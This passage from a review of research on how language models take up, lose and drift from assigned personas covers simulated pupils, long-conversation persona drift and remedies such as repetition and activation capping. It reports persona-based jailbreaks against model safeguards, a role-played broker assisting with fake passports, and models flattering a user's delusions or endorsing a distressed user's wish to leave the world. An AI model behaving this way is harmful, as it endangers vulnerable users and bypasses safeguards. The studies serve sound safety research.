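| Correct but incomplete | Keep the steps and add the missing ones |
| Contains a needless step | Leave the step out and explain why |
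| Contains a harmful step | Reject the step and explain the danger |
| In the wrong order | Reorder the steps and say so |
| Complete and correct | Keep everything and flag nothing |

Existing benchmarks offer ways to produce some of these lists. *APTBench* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model spoil a correct plan by moving a step ahead of one it depends on, removing an essential step, or adding a harmful one. Someone would still have to write the unnecessary but harmless steps that White and colleagues worried about.

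Harder cases could follow *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), which describes how to build eight-step software workflows with a plausible mistake in the fifth step. The last three steps carry the mistake into testing and final checks, so a model that follows the workflow will seem to confirm its own error. For the charity, the equivalent would be a later step to check the typist's work.

The researchers would then compare four prompts for each task:

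1. The goal and the relevant facts, with a request for a plan.
2. The same prompt with the user's steps added.
3. The recipe without the request to identify unnecessary steps.
4. The full recipe.

Comparing the first two prompts would measure how strongly the user's list influences the plan:

Pull of a needless step = share of plans that include it when the user names it − share that include it when the user gives only the goal

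Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typist appears in 5% of plans when the charity gives only its goal, 60% when it adds its steps, 50% with the shortened recipe and 15% with the full one. Compared with giving only the goal, the plain list raises the typist's rate by 55 points and the full recipe raises it by 10. The request to identify unnecessary steps accounts for 35 of the 45 points between them. The researchers could also replace "we know that we need to" with "we are thinking of" to see whether less certain wording makes the increase smaller.

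Researchers testing the recipe pattern would need to count separately how often the model flagged needless steps, dropped them without comment, or flagged necessary ones, because a general score for plan quality wouldn't be enough. *StepBench* (2026) has criteria for critical failures, such as a step that contradicts the goal, steps that contradict each other, or a plan too vague to follow. It also accepts valid plans that differ from the reference, as a fair test of recipes would need to. But the plan with the typist would probably pass, because it is clear and reaches the goal.

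They should run all four prompts in several wordings and on several models, with hidden reasoning on and off where possible. Strong models may already point out a needless step in the user's list. If so, the full recipe would do no better than the second prompt, and users could just describe their goal and the steps they had planned.

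## Does a model take up an assigned persona, and how long does it keep it?

Models can usually imitate a famous character, at least at first, but they are bad at playing someone who knows less than they do. They can also lose a persona during a conversation. In one long test, models playing fictional characters were measurably less in character by the seventh round of ordinary requests, but they stayed in character for most of a hundred rounds when the user kept asking about the character. A model can lose its persona in a single turn if the software stops sending the persona instructions.

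### Pupils who score too well

A model may never take up a persona that limits what it knows. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had answered. The prompt asked the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that the student might not always be right.

The last column of the table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distribution of scores and that of half the pupils. This measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

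| Who answered | Average score | Distance from the pupils' spread |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the pupils | 68.7% | (reference) |
| The other half | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

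Random guessing came closer to the children's spread of scores than any model did. The stronger OpenAI and Google models were also less realistic than the weaker ones. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian made no real difference.

Part of the gap may come from the prompt. If 69% of pupils get a question right, the most common answer among them is the right one, so a model that always gives the typical pupil's answer could score close to 100%. To match the pupils' average, it would have to get some questions wrong, and the prompt doesn't specify which or how many. The prompt also describes only one pupil, so it doesn't call for varied answers. Even so, a teacher who tried out a worksheet on this simulated class would learn nothing about which questions children find hard.

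Balog and Bakken got significantly closer to the real scores by restricting what the model could use. The model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, then has to answer from those statements alone, much as a child might answer from what they remember. Running the two stages takes a program, and a user can't get the same effect just by assigning a persona.

Basil and colleagues found that low-knowledge personas can reduce accuracy, but a lower score isn't necessarily realistic. *StudentSim* (2026) describes two ways a model can fail when prompted to act as a student. It may solve problems beyond the student's level, or it may exaggerate the student's weakness and miss problems the student would have solved. ChatGPT-3.5 exaggerated in a similar way when it declined to do mathematics while playing a physically disabled person. According to *PS²* (2026), handwritten prompts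 give "limited and sometimes inconsistent control" over a simulated student's ability.

Besides revealing knowledge that its persona shouldn't have, a model can speak and react out of character. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students. The students all used equally complex language, whatever their supposed level, and didn't respond emotionally as real students would. A charity that asks a model to read a leaflet as someone with little schooling could have the same problem and wrongly conclude that the leaflet is clear.

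Most of this research also evaluates single answers. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) points out that few studies test whether simulated behaviour lasts through a long interaction.

### The first measurements of drift

White and colleagues warned that instructions may fade as output accumulates. In the entry for the Infinite Generation pattern, they explained that the model receives its earlier outputs along with the prompt, and may stop following the original instructions if they no longer fit in its input. They advised users to monitor the output and correct the model when necessary.

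Their explanation covers instructions that drop out of the context window. Later researchers found that models also drift while the instructions are still there.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with a fixed question and had the copy answer that instead. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. If the system prompt was "Always reply in French", for example, the question might be about what tourists do in London, and the program would estimate the probability that the reply was in French.

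In 200 conversations between two chatbots, LLaMA-2-70B on average followed its system prompt significantly less well within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt. For example, a chatbot told to speak French could start to sound joyful because its partner had been told to be joyful. Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to its system prompt weakened as the conversation grew longer.

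These results are now mainly of historical interest, since LLaMA-2 is far weaker than current models. They also concern instructions in general, not only personas. The 100 system prompts came from five categories, and only one was about the chatbot's character. The others covered languages, output formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers.

The set-up also makes it hard to separate the effect of conversation length from that of the other chatbot. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a partner that had no system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instructions didn't explain the drift. But the partner was still a chatbot, so the result may not apply to conversations with people, who write differently.

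### Testing a character over 102 rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues later replaced the second chatbot with a fixed list of user messages in *Persistent Personas?* (2025). They tested seven models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of the open models Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. Each model played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in role, even if asked whether it was an AI.

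One kind of conversation was an interview about the character, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The other used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. Both kinds lasted 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of conversations in a large public collection of chatbot logs.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues wanted to ask each character more than 1,200 test questions at different points in the conversation. Creating a new conversation for every question would have been far too expensive, so they used a method they call dialogue conditioning:

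1. Give the model its character, send it the 102 user messages one at a time, and save the whole conversation.
2. Cut the saved conversation at ten evenly spaced points. This produces ten openings, from an empty one to the full conversation.
3. Put a test question after one of the openings, as if it were the user's next message, and record the model's answer.
4. Go back to the same saved opening for the next test question, so that no test question affects another.
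5. Repeat this for every opening, and compare the scores.

With *t* rounds and *n* openings, the cuts come after

k = ⌊i × t / (n − 1)⌋ rounds, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 102 rounds and ten openings, this gives cuts after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. The first opening is the same as an ordinary single-question test.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also ran everything on the same models without a persona, as a control. If a model with a persona gets worse at following instructions after 90 rounds, this baseline shows whether the length of the conversation alone would have had the same effect.

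The method makes the conversations less realistic, since the user messages are the same whatever the model answers. A real user might remark that Gaston has stopped boasting, and that remark could lead the model to resume the persona.

### How the characters faded

An LLM judge rated the persona fidelity of every reply in the saved conversations, scoring from 1 to 5 how well it matched the character's background, how well it matched the character's style, and how well it avoided out-of-character remarks, such as a mention of being a language model. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on.

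Models stayed faithful to the persona for much longer in interviews than in conversations where the user made ordinary requests. With ordinary requests, fidelity was significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, it became significantly lower only in the last few rounds. The difference remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so longer answers don't explain it.

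Models also got worse at answering test questions about the character's life and expertise, and here the two kinds of conversation didn't differ significantly. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers the same model gave without a persona.

The wording of the answers changed in the same direction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program to find word patterns that distinguished answers with a persona from answers without one. When Gemini played Gaston, one typical pattern combined "Gaston" and "fights", while the answers without a persona often contained "As an AI". After the full conversation, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start, as the models were returning to their default assistant persona.

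The context window was never full. The larger Nemotron model came closest, using 96,000 of its 131,000 tokens, while Gemini used less than a tenth of its window. The system prompt was therefore still in the context at every turn, so White and colleagues' explanation can't account for the loss.

Larger models lost less of the character than smaller ones, but the loss was still significant in the largest. The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so extrapolating this trend to them would be risky.

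The characters were also unusually theatrical. It is easy to notice when Gaston boasts and when he stops, whereas a security reviewer already sounds much like the default assistant, so it has less style to lose and a judge would find the loss harder to detect. The results are more concerning for roles that depend on behaving differently from an ordinary chatbot. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that should teach by asking questions but may start giving correct answers if it slips back into its default persona. Tutoring also resembles their task-oriented conversations, where the characters faded fastest.

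### What returned as the persona faded

Ji and colleagues found that personas make models worse at following other instructions in a single task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the same effect at the start of a conversation, but it shrank as the persona faded. In the interviews, the quality of answers to general requests rose until it matched the no-persona baseline. In the task-oriented conversations, answer quality rose at first and then fell, with or without a persona.

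On general requests, the judge agreed with a human rater only slightly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.12), partly because both answers were often equally good. IFBench, which is checked by a program like IFEval, gives a more reliable result. Models with a persona scored lower than the baseline in most rounds, and most changes over time were too small to be significant. In long task-oriented conversations, the two scores met, but only because the baseline score fell.

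Refusals changed more clearly. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start of the conversation, models with a persona answered more of the harmful requests than the baseline, but also refused more of the harmless ones. As it went on, they refused more of the harmful requests, eventually matching or passing the baseline. The judge and the human rater agreed on 98% of a sample of these refusals.

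Refusals of harmless requests rose in the interviews and fell in the task-oriented conversations. In one interview, the larger Gemma model played Mary Sibley, a witch from a television series. At the start, it was willing to describe how to stage a massacre for a TV show, but after 102 rounds it refused. Some refusals were in character. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give out Minnie Mouse's home address.

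A single-question safety test would therefore have tested these characters when they were most likely to answer harmful requests, but it would have missed the later rise in needless refusals. A developer can mistake the loss of a persona for an improvement in safety or instruction following when the model has only returned to its default behaviour.

### Can a model lose its default persona too?

A model can also drift from its default persona. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied this in long coding sessions where nobody had asked the model to play a character. They collected 57 sessions from volunteers who had used a coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI.

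At various points in a session, the researchers copied part of the preceding text, added an unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. The original stayed unchanged, so earlier questions couldn't affect later answers. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns.

The main test had five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" An LLM judge gave 3 points to an answer in the usual assistant manner, for instance one that began by saying it had no personal preferences. An answer that simply chose Python and praised it got 0. The drift gap is

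Gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

so a positive gap means that the real session made the model sound less like the default assistant.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user messages, nearly all of them at 12 points in the session. The gap was at least 0.30 points, their threshold for drift, in 17 of the models. This table shows some of the range:

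| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (one point in the session) | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Small | 2.75 | 2.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
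| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither the company that made the model nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. Ding and colleagues find Claude Opus 4.1 puzzling because it hardly changed while other Claude models drifted a lot. Llama 3.3 and Opus 4.1 both had small gaps, but for different reasons. Llama 3.3 sounded like a default assistant after both texts, whereas Opus 4.1 was already expressing preferences after the filler and scored below 1, so its score had little room to fall.

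Newer models vary just as much. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

Much of the drift happened almost at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step, while Haiku 4.5 took about five steps to reach a similar gap and Sonnet 4.6 about 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had about the same effect. The drift therefore seems to be a response to a certain kind of text more than to the time spent in one conversation.

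Summarising the history didn't reliably reduce the gap. When a session gets too long, a coding agent replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Ding and colleagues compared the gap before and after 169 compactions and found an average change of −0.03 points, too small to count as a reset. In the 23-model session, the gap rose after a compaction about as often as it fell.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation in their study. All 23 models continued a session written by Claude, so most were reading text from another company's model. GPT-5-mini may have adopted Claude's more personal manner simply because the transcript was full of it. A model might behave differently after hours of its own work, and nobody has tested this for all 23.

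The size of the drift also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.17 points with the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so at least one judge's scores showed the opposite of drift. The judges agreed more on which models drifted more, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single figure.

The same sessions also affected the format of answers, which may matter more to a developer than whether a coding agent has a favourite language. Ding and colleagues asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction. Across three sessions, the answers were typically 1.5 to 10 times as long after the real session as after filler. Sonnet 4.6 still answered correctly when the prompt specified the exact output, such as one word or a fixed piece of JSON. A template that leaves room for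 extra text may therefore be less reliable late in a session than in a fresh chat.

### When the software drops the persona

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes what happened when a program failed to resend the persona at every turn.

The study began with a real incident in February 2026 involving "Paul", a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through Discord. The software regularly sent the agent an automatic message, called a heartbeat, to check whether anything needed doing. After a series of heartbeats, the agent answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also said it couldn't message the user on Discord, where they were talking.

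The model lost its persona because the software added it to the system prompt when a session started but left it out when the session resumed. In one test session, about 17,000 characters of instructions disappeared between the first turn and the second, while the conversation history remained. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats made the model gradually drop the persona. But when the persona was in the system prompt at every turn, there were no failures in 46 attempts, including an exact replay of the incident.

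This mistake served as an experiment because it removed the persona from the system prompt but left it in the conversation. Fraile Navarro ran sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then sent the user's greeting. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise the chat channel, or sent the user the code it normally used to acknowledge a heartbeat. Without the persona in the system prompt, 37 of 40 sessions failed, including all ten with only one heartbeat. None of the 20 sessions with the persona in the system prompt failed.

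Losing the system prompt didn't always cause a visible failure. When the preceding exchange was a conversation with a person and included many details about Paul, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. Putting the persona back into the system prompt also worked in all ten sessions.

In the original incident, the user restored normal conversation by writing, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate." In the experiment, the same message worked in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Even then, the recovery could be superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul. Most said they were Claude, and a few explained that Paul was the bot's name. All 17 agents that still had the persona in their system prompt answered as Paul, though they also mentioned the underlying model.

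These counts use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the people and models scoring the answers disagreed. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the revision hardly affects the conclusion. The two groups can be hard to tell apart, though. An agent that called itself Paul and mentioned Opus 4.5 counted as Paul, while one that called itself Claude and mentioned Paul as its label didn't.

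An agent can also change identity without any sign in the conversation. When Fraile Navarro removed the name Paul from the greeting, none of ten agents without the system prompt talked about Paul as a third person, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly. The 20 agents that seemed fine after a conversation with a person might also have changed identity, since that count covers only visible failures.

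Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes between a persona represented in the text and one that the model enacts. An agent may have much information about Paul in its history and still speak as Claude. The experiments cover only one model and one agent program, so failure rates may be very different with others. But other developers have reported the same fault, so anyone who gives a persona to a long-running agent should check what the software sends when a session resumes.

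### What counts as losing a persona?

These studies measure different things, which is one reason why they don't give a single figure for how long a persona lasts. Another definition comes from Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, who generated conversations between a simulated client and a chatbot. They asked the client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at later turns. A program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the two:

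Drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding. The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, so an unchanged answer gives a drift of 0.

| Work | What the researchers compared | What counted as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Answers to a fixed question at each round | The answer no longer followed the system prompt |
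| Luo and Laban | Answers before and during the conversation | The meaning of the answer changed |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Answers at different points, with and without a persona | The answer was less true to the character |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers after a real session and after filler | The model sounded less like the default assistant |
| Fraile Navarro | Agents with and without the persona in the system prompt | The agent stopped speaking as the persona |

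Luo and Laban's measure doesn't require a description of how the character should behave, but it also doesn't distinguish a fault from a reasonable change. If an anxious client talks to a good counsellor and calms down, the client's answer about emotions will change, and the measure will record drift. A client who stays equally anxious whatever the counsellor says would get a perfect score.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured persona loss as movement towards the default assistant, while Ding and colleagues measured it as movement away from the default assistant. Suppose a model assigned the persona of an impatient chef is polite after forty rounds and says that as an AI it has no favourite dish. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' judge would mark it down for breaking character, but Ding and colleagues' judge would give it full marks. If the model were polite but still called itself the chef,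 it would lose points for style in the first study but pass Fraile Navarro's identity question.

A developer who wants to know how long a persona will last should therefore test whether it keeps doing what it is for. A tutor that should teach by asking questions can be measured by how often it gives the answer away, and an agent with a name and a history by whether it still identifies itself as that character. Either test should use the kind of conversation real users will have, because a persona that lasts through a hundred interview questions may still slip after a few requests for recipes.

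## Why do models lose the persona, and what slows the loss?

A model can lose a persona that is still in its system prompt, and nobody has established why. The prompt may get a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows, or the conversation may draw the model towards another way of speaking, often the default assistant's. Repeating the persona slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Pointing out the particular behaviour that has faded seems to work better, although the main evidence comes from a test that favoured this method.

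### A shrinking share of attention

A language model predicts the next token by combining information from all the tokens before it. Components called attention heads control how much each earlier token contributes by giving it a weight. Each head's weights add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the text means less on the rest.

Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens and an attention head spreads its attention evenly across all tokens. When the whole text is 800 tokens, the system prompt gets 200 / 800, or 25%, of the attention. At 5,000 tokens it gets 4%, and at 20,000 it gets 1%.

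Real attention heads don't spread their attention evenly across tokens. Li and colleagues tracked one head of LLaMA-2-7B through 12 conversations between chatbots. The share of attention on the system prompt hardly changed while the model was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. With even attention, it would have fallen a little with every token, no matter which chatbot wrote it.

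Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own text stays close to what is already in the conversation, while the other speaker's messages bring in something new. They prove a version of this for a simplified model that lacks several standard components. In one part of the proof, they also model the user's words as random points, which real messages are not, so the proof supports the idea only loosely.

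They call the falling share attention decay and claim only that it occurs together with drift. An attention head's weights are only one of the factors that determine the next token, so a low share doesn't prove that the system prompt has lost its influence.

### Giving the instructions more weight

If attention decay causes the loss, giving the system prompt more attention should slow it. Li and colleagues designed a method for this called split-softmax. If π is the system prompt's share of a head's attention, the new share is

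π′ = π^k, with k between 0 and 1

The method then rescales the other weights so that the total is still 1. A smaller k has a stronger effect, and k = 1 changes nothing. With k = 0.5, the new share is the square root of the old one:

| Length of the text | System prompt's share with even attention | Share after split-softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 800 tokens | 25% | 50% |
| 5,000 tokens | 4% | 20% |
| 20,000 tokens | 1% | 10% |

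*Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes split-softmax as guaranteeing the system prompt a minimum share of attention, but the formula only makes that share larger at every conversation length. The share still falls as the conversation grows.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods on LLaMA-2-70B. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three lowered the model's MMLU score, and stronger settings lowered it more, so a fair comparison uses settings that lower the score by the same amount.

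On that basis, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as the other methods. But it beat repetition only early in the conversation. Repetition worked better in later rounds, which are the rounds that matter for a persona that has to last. The experiment used only five system prompts, so the difference may not hold for others.

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, changed the attention mechanism more drastically. Their method computes attention over the instructions and over the rest of the text separately, then mixes the results:

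output = 0.6 × result from the instructions + 0.4 × result from the rest

This does fix the share. The instructions keep 60% of the weight however long the conversation gets.

They tested it with 28 instructions that a program can check, such as starting each response with "Indeed", in conversations of 10, 25 or 50 turns. The replies followed the instruction until five turns before the final test, when the researchers inserted a reply that broke it. The table shows how often two of Google's open models followed the instruction at the end, averaged over the three lengths.

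| Remedy | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 57% |
| Rewrite the reply that broke the instruction | 52% | 64% |
| Repeat the instruction | 78% | 63% |
| Summarise the conversation and repeat the instruction | 79% | 61% |
| Separate attention for instructions | 83% | 41% |

The paper's advertised improvement of up to 79% is relative. The score rose from 46% to 83%, a gain of 37 percentage points, and repeating the instruction was enough to achieve 31 of them. On Gemma 7B, separate attention made results worse, mainly because the model more often failed to give a proper answer.

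Giving the instructions more than 60% of the weight broke Gemma 7B altogether. At 80%, one reply began with "Indeed", as instructed, and then repeated the word "exorbit" over and over.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler method that adds a constant to the instruction tokens' scores before each head turns its scores into weights. It matched or beat the alternatives on 15 tasks, but the paper warns that too large a boost can suppress parts of the conversation that the model needs. This is a bigger problem for personas than for rules like starting every reply with "Indeed", because replying in character depends more on what the user said.

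Robinette and colleagues didn't test personas, and they put their instructions in user messages instead of a system prompt. Their results support the general idea of protecting instructions more than any particular way of keeping a model in character.

### Models copy their own earlier replies

Robinette and colleagues also found a cause of drift that has little to do with text length. They wrote conversation histories that began with the instruction and in which the model's earlier replies either all followed it or all broke it.

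After 50 turns, Llama 3 70B followed the instruction 78% of the time if its earlier replies had done so and 16% of the time if they hadn't. The two histories were almost equally long, so the amount of accumulated text can't explain the gap. After 10 turns, the figures were 83% and 59%.

Llama 3 8B even picked up instructions it had never received. When the earlier replies followed an instruction that was missing from the conversation, the model complied 55% of the time. When it had received the instruction but the earlier replies were ordinary ones, it complied only 42% of the time. (With neither, the figure was 34%, because a model can easily avoid a word such as "hate" by accident.)

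This suggests that the loss of a persona could reinforce itself, because each reply the model writes out of character becomes an example for the next one. It might also help explain why the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study faded fastest when users made ordinary requests. If the model is playing Gaston and gives a plain shortbread recipe, that recipe becomes an example of Gaston writing plainly.

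On Gemma 2 27B, repeating the instruction helped far more than rewriting the bad reply, so the model seems to need the instruction as well as good examples.

### Measuring how close a model is to the default assistant

Another explanation is that training has made the default assistant the easiest character for a chatbot to play, so a model returns to it whenever the conversation allows. Testing this requires a way to measure how far a model is from its default. Lu and colleagues found one in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

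1. They gave the model 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, which made 1,200 answers per role.
2. An LLM judge identified the answers in which the model had taken up the role, and the researchers discarded the rest.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role.
4. They did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself.
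5. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the model's default.

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, called the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model is acting as its usual self.

As a check, they also looked for the main way the roles differ, without using the default answers. This gave a similar direction in all three models, with roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and fantastical roles such as bard and ghost at the other.

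Pushing the activations along the axis also changes how the model behaves. When Qwen played a debugger and had to give its name, it normally said it was Qwen. Pushing its activations away from the assistant end made it introduce itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

The three models typically played roles like debugger or lawyer while still identifying as an AI, which fits the idea that a model has less of a persona to lose when the role is professional than when it is theatrical.

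### Drifting away from the default

In their main test of drift, Lu and colleagues gave the models no persona and no system prompt. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, of up to 15 turns each. The models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved far from it when the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed whether AI systems are self-aware. The pattern was the same whichever of three models played the user.

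These models had no assigned role and drifted away from the default assistant, the opposite direction to Gaston and the other fictional characters. In one conversation, the user came to believe they were awakening an AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied that the user was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, not on its previous position. This fits poorly with the attention decay explanation, under which the amount of text should matter. But the effects of length and content are hard to separate, because a user's messages become more personal or insistent as a conversation develops.

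### Holding the model in place

The remedy that follows from the Assistant Axis is activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If h is the activations at some stage of processing, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it and τ is the minimum, the new activations are

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose the minimum is 5. If the model's position is 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) is −2, so the method adds 2 units along the axis and brings the model back to 5. If its position is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) is 0 and nothing changes.

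Lu and colleagues set the minimum at roughly the default assistant's usual position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that use a harmful persona to get around a model's safeguards. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They used the same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new tests.

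The 60% figure is for deliberate attacks. Lu and colleagues also replayed a few conversations that had drifted on their own, using the same user messages with capping turned on. Qwen gave more measured answers about AI consciousness. Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it responded to the signs of distress. These results are encouraging, but there are too few to show how often capping works.

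Capping doesn't help a developer who wants to keep a theatrical character, because it holds the model near the default assistant, which is where a fading character is going anyway. A developer could easily reverse the formula to set a maximum, but that would keep the model away from the default without keeping it close to any particular character. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma very far from the assistant end, both started to write mystical, poetic prose.

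### Does one explanation cover both directions?

One example from Lu and colleagues does show a role-playing model returning to the default. A user told Qwen to act as an information broker who deals in insider trading, and the model started far from the assistant end. Questions about the character's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations and practical advice moved it back. When the user later asked for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had gone along with earlier requests.

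Luz de Araujo and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since their characters lasted longest in interviews about themselves. Both kinds of drift could therefore have a single cause. The model may adopt whatever manner suits the recent messages, answering a request for a recipe as the assistant and a plea for comfort as a devoted friend.

Ding and colleagues' results don't fully fit this. Long coding sessions made many of their models sound less like the default assistant, whereas coding kept Lu and colleagues' models close to it. Ding and colleagues used far longer sessions full of another model's text, and they judged the wording of answers instead of measuring activations, which might explain the difference.

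A broader version of the idea uses the term "attractor" from physics and mathematics, which means a state that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns to look for attractors, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it.

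When copies of the same model debated each other, their replies ended up in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The same thing happened when neither side had a position to defend, so the assigned roles weren't responsible. The final replies of two different models were on average 23.6% closer together when they debated each other than when each debated its own copies. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

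Some models lose even a minimal persona, such as an instruction to support or oppose a statement. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models assigned to oppose the statement sometimes came to support it. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned towards support when assigned no side, so its stance may have lasted because it matched the model's default.

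On this view, a model starts from its assigned persona, and the conversation shifts it towards the behaviour it tends to settle into with that partner. Li and colleagues' chatbots, which began to follow each other's instructions, would be another example.

Ko and Geiping didn't test this account on persona drift, which they discuss only as related work, and their conversations had no human in them. Models also don't always settle into the default assistant. Ko and Geiping cite a report from Anthropic that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, usually progressed from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. If a model can settle into any behaviour, the account explains very little unless it predicts which one in advance.

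A direct test would start one copy of a model with a persona and another without, then send both the same user messages. If attractors are the explanation, the two copies should end up behaving alike. Both should behave like the default assistant after ordinary requests and very differently from it after emotional ones.

### Repeating, reminding and correcting

Most people can't change a model's attention or activations, but they can send it messages. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues compared three kinds of message in 1,200 conversations. The persona was a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student, and DeepSeek also played the friend. Every conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each side.

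After every four turns, all four models rated the latest part of the conversation without seeing the persona. They used 18 items from a clinical questionnaire on ADHD symptoms, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the symptoms had disappeared from the student's conversation by the end.

The researchers tried to slow this with one of the following:

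- **Reinjection:** the full persona prompt again, introduced as a reminder.
- **A short reminder:** two fixed sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt and reflect it naturally.
- **A behaviour-specific correction:** two to four new sentences about the symptoms that the student was showing too little or too much. DeepSeek wrote them after comparing the latest ratings with those from the first four turns.

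For a tutor who is supposed to teach by asking questions, a behaviour-specific correction might be:

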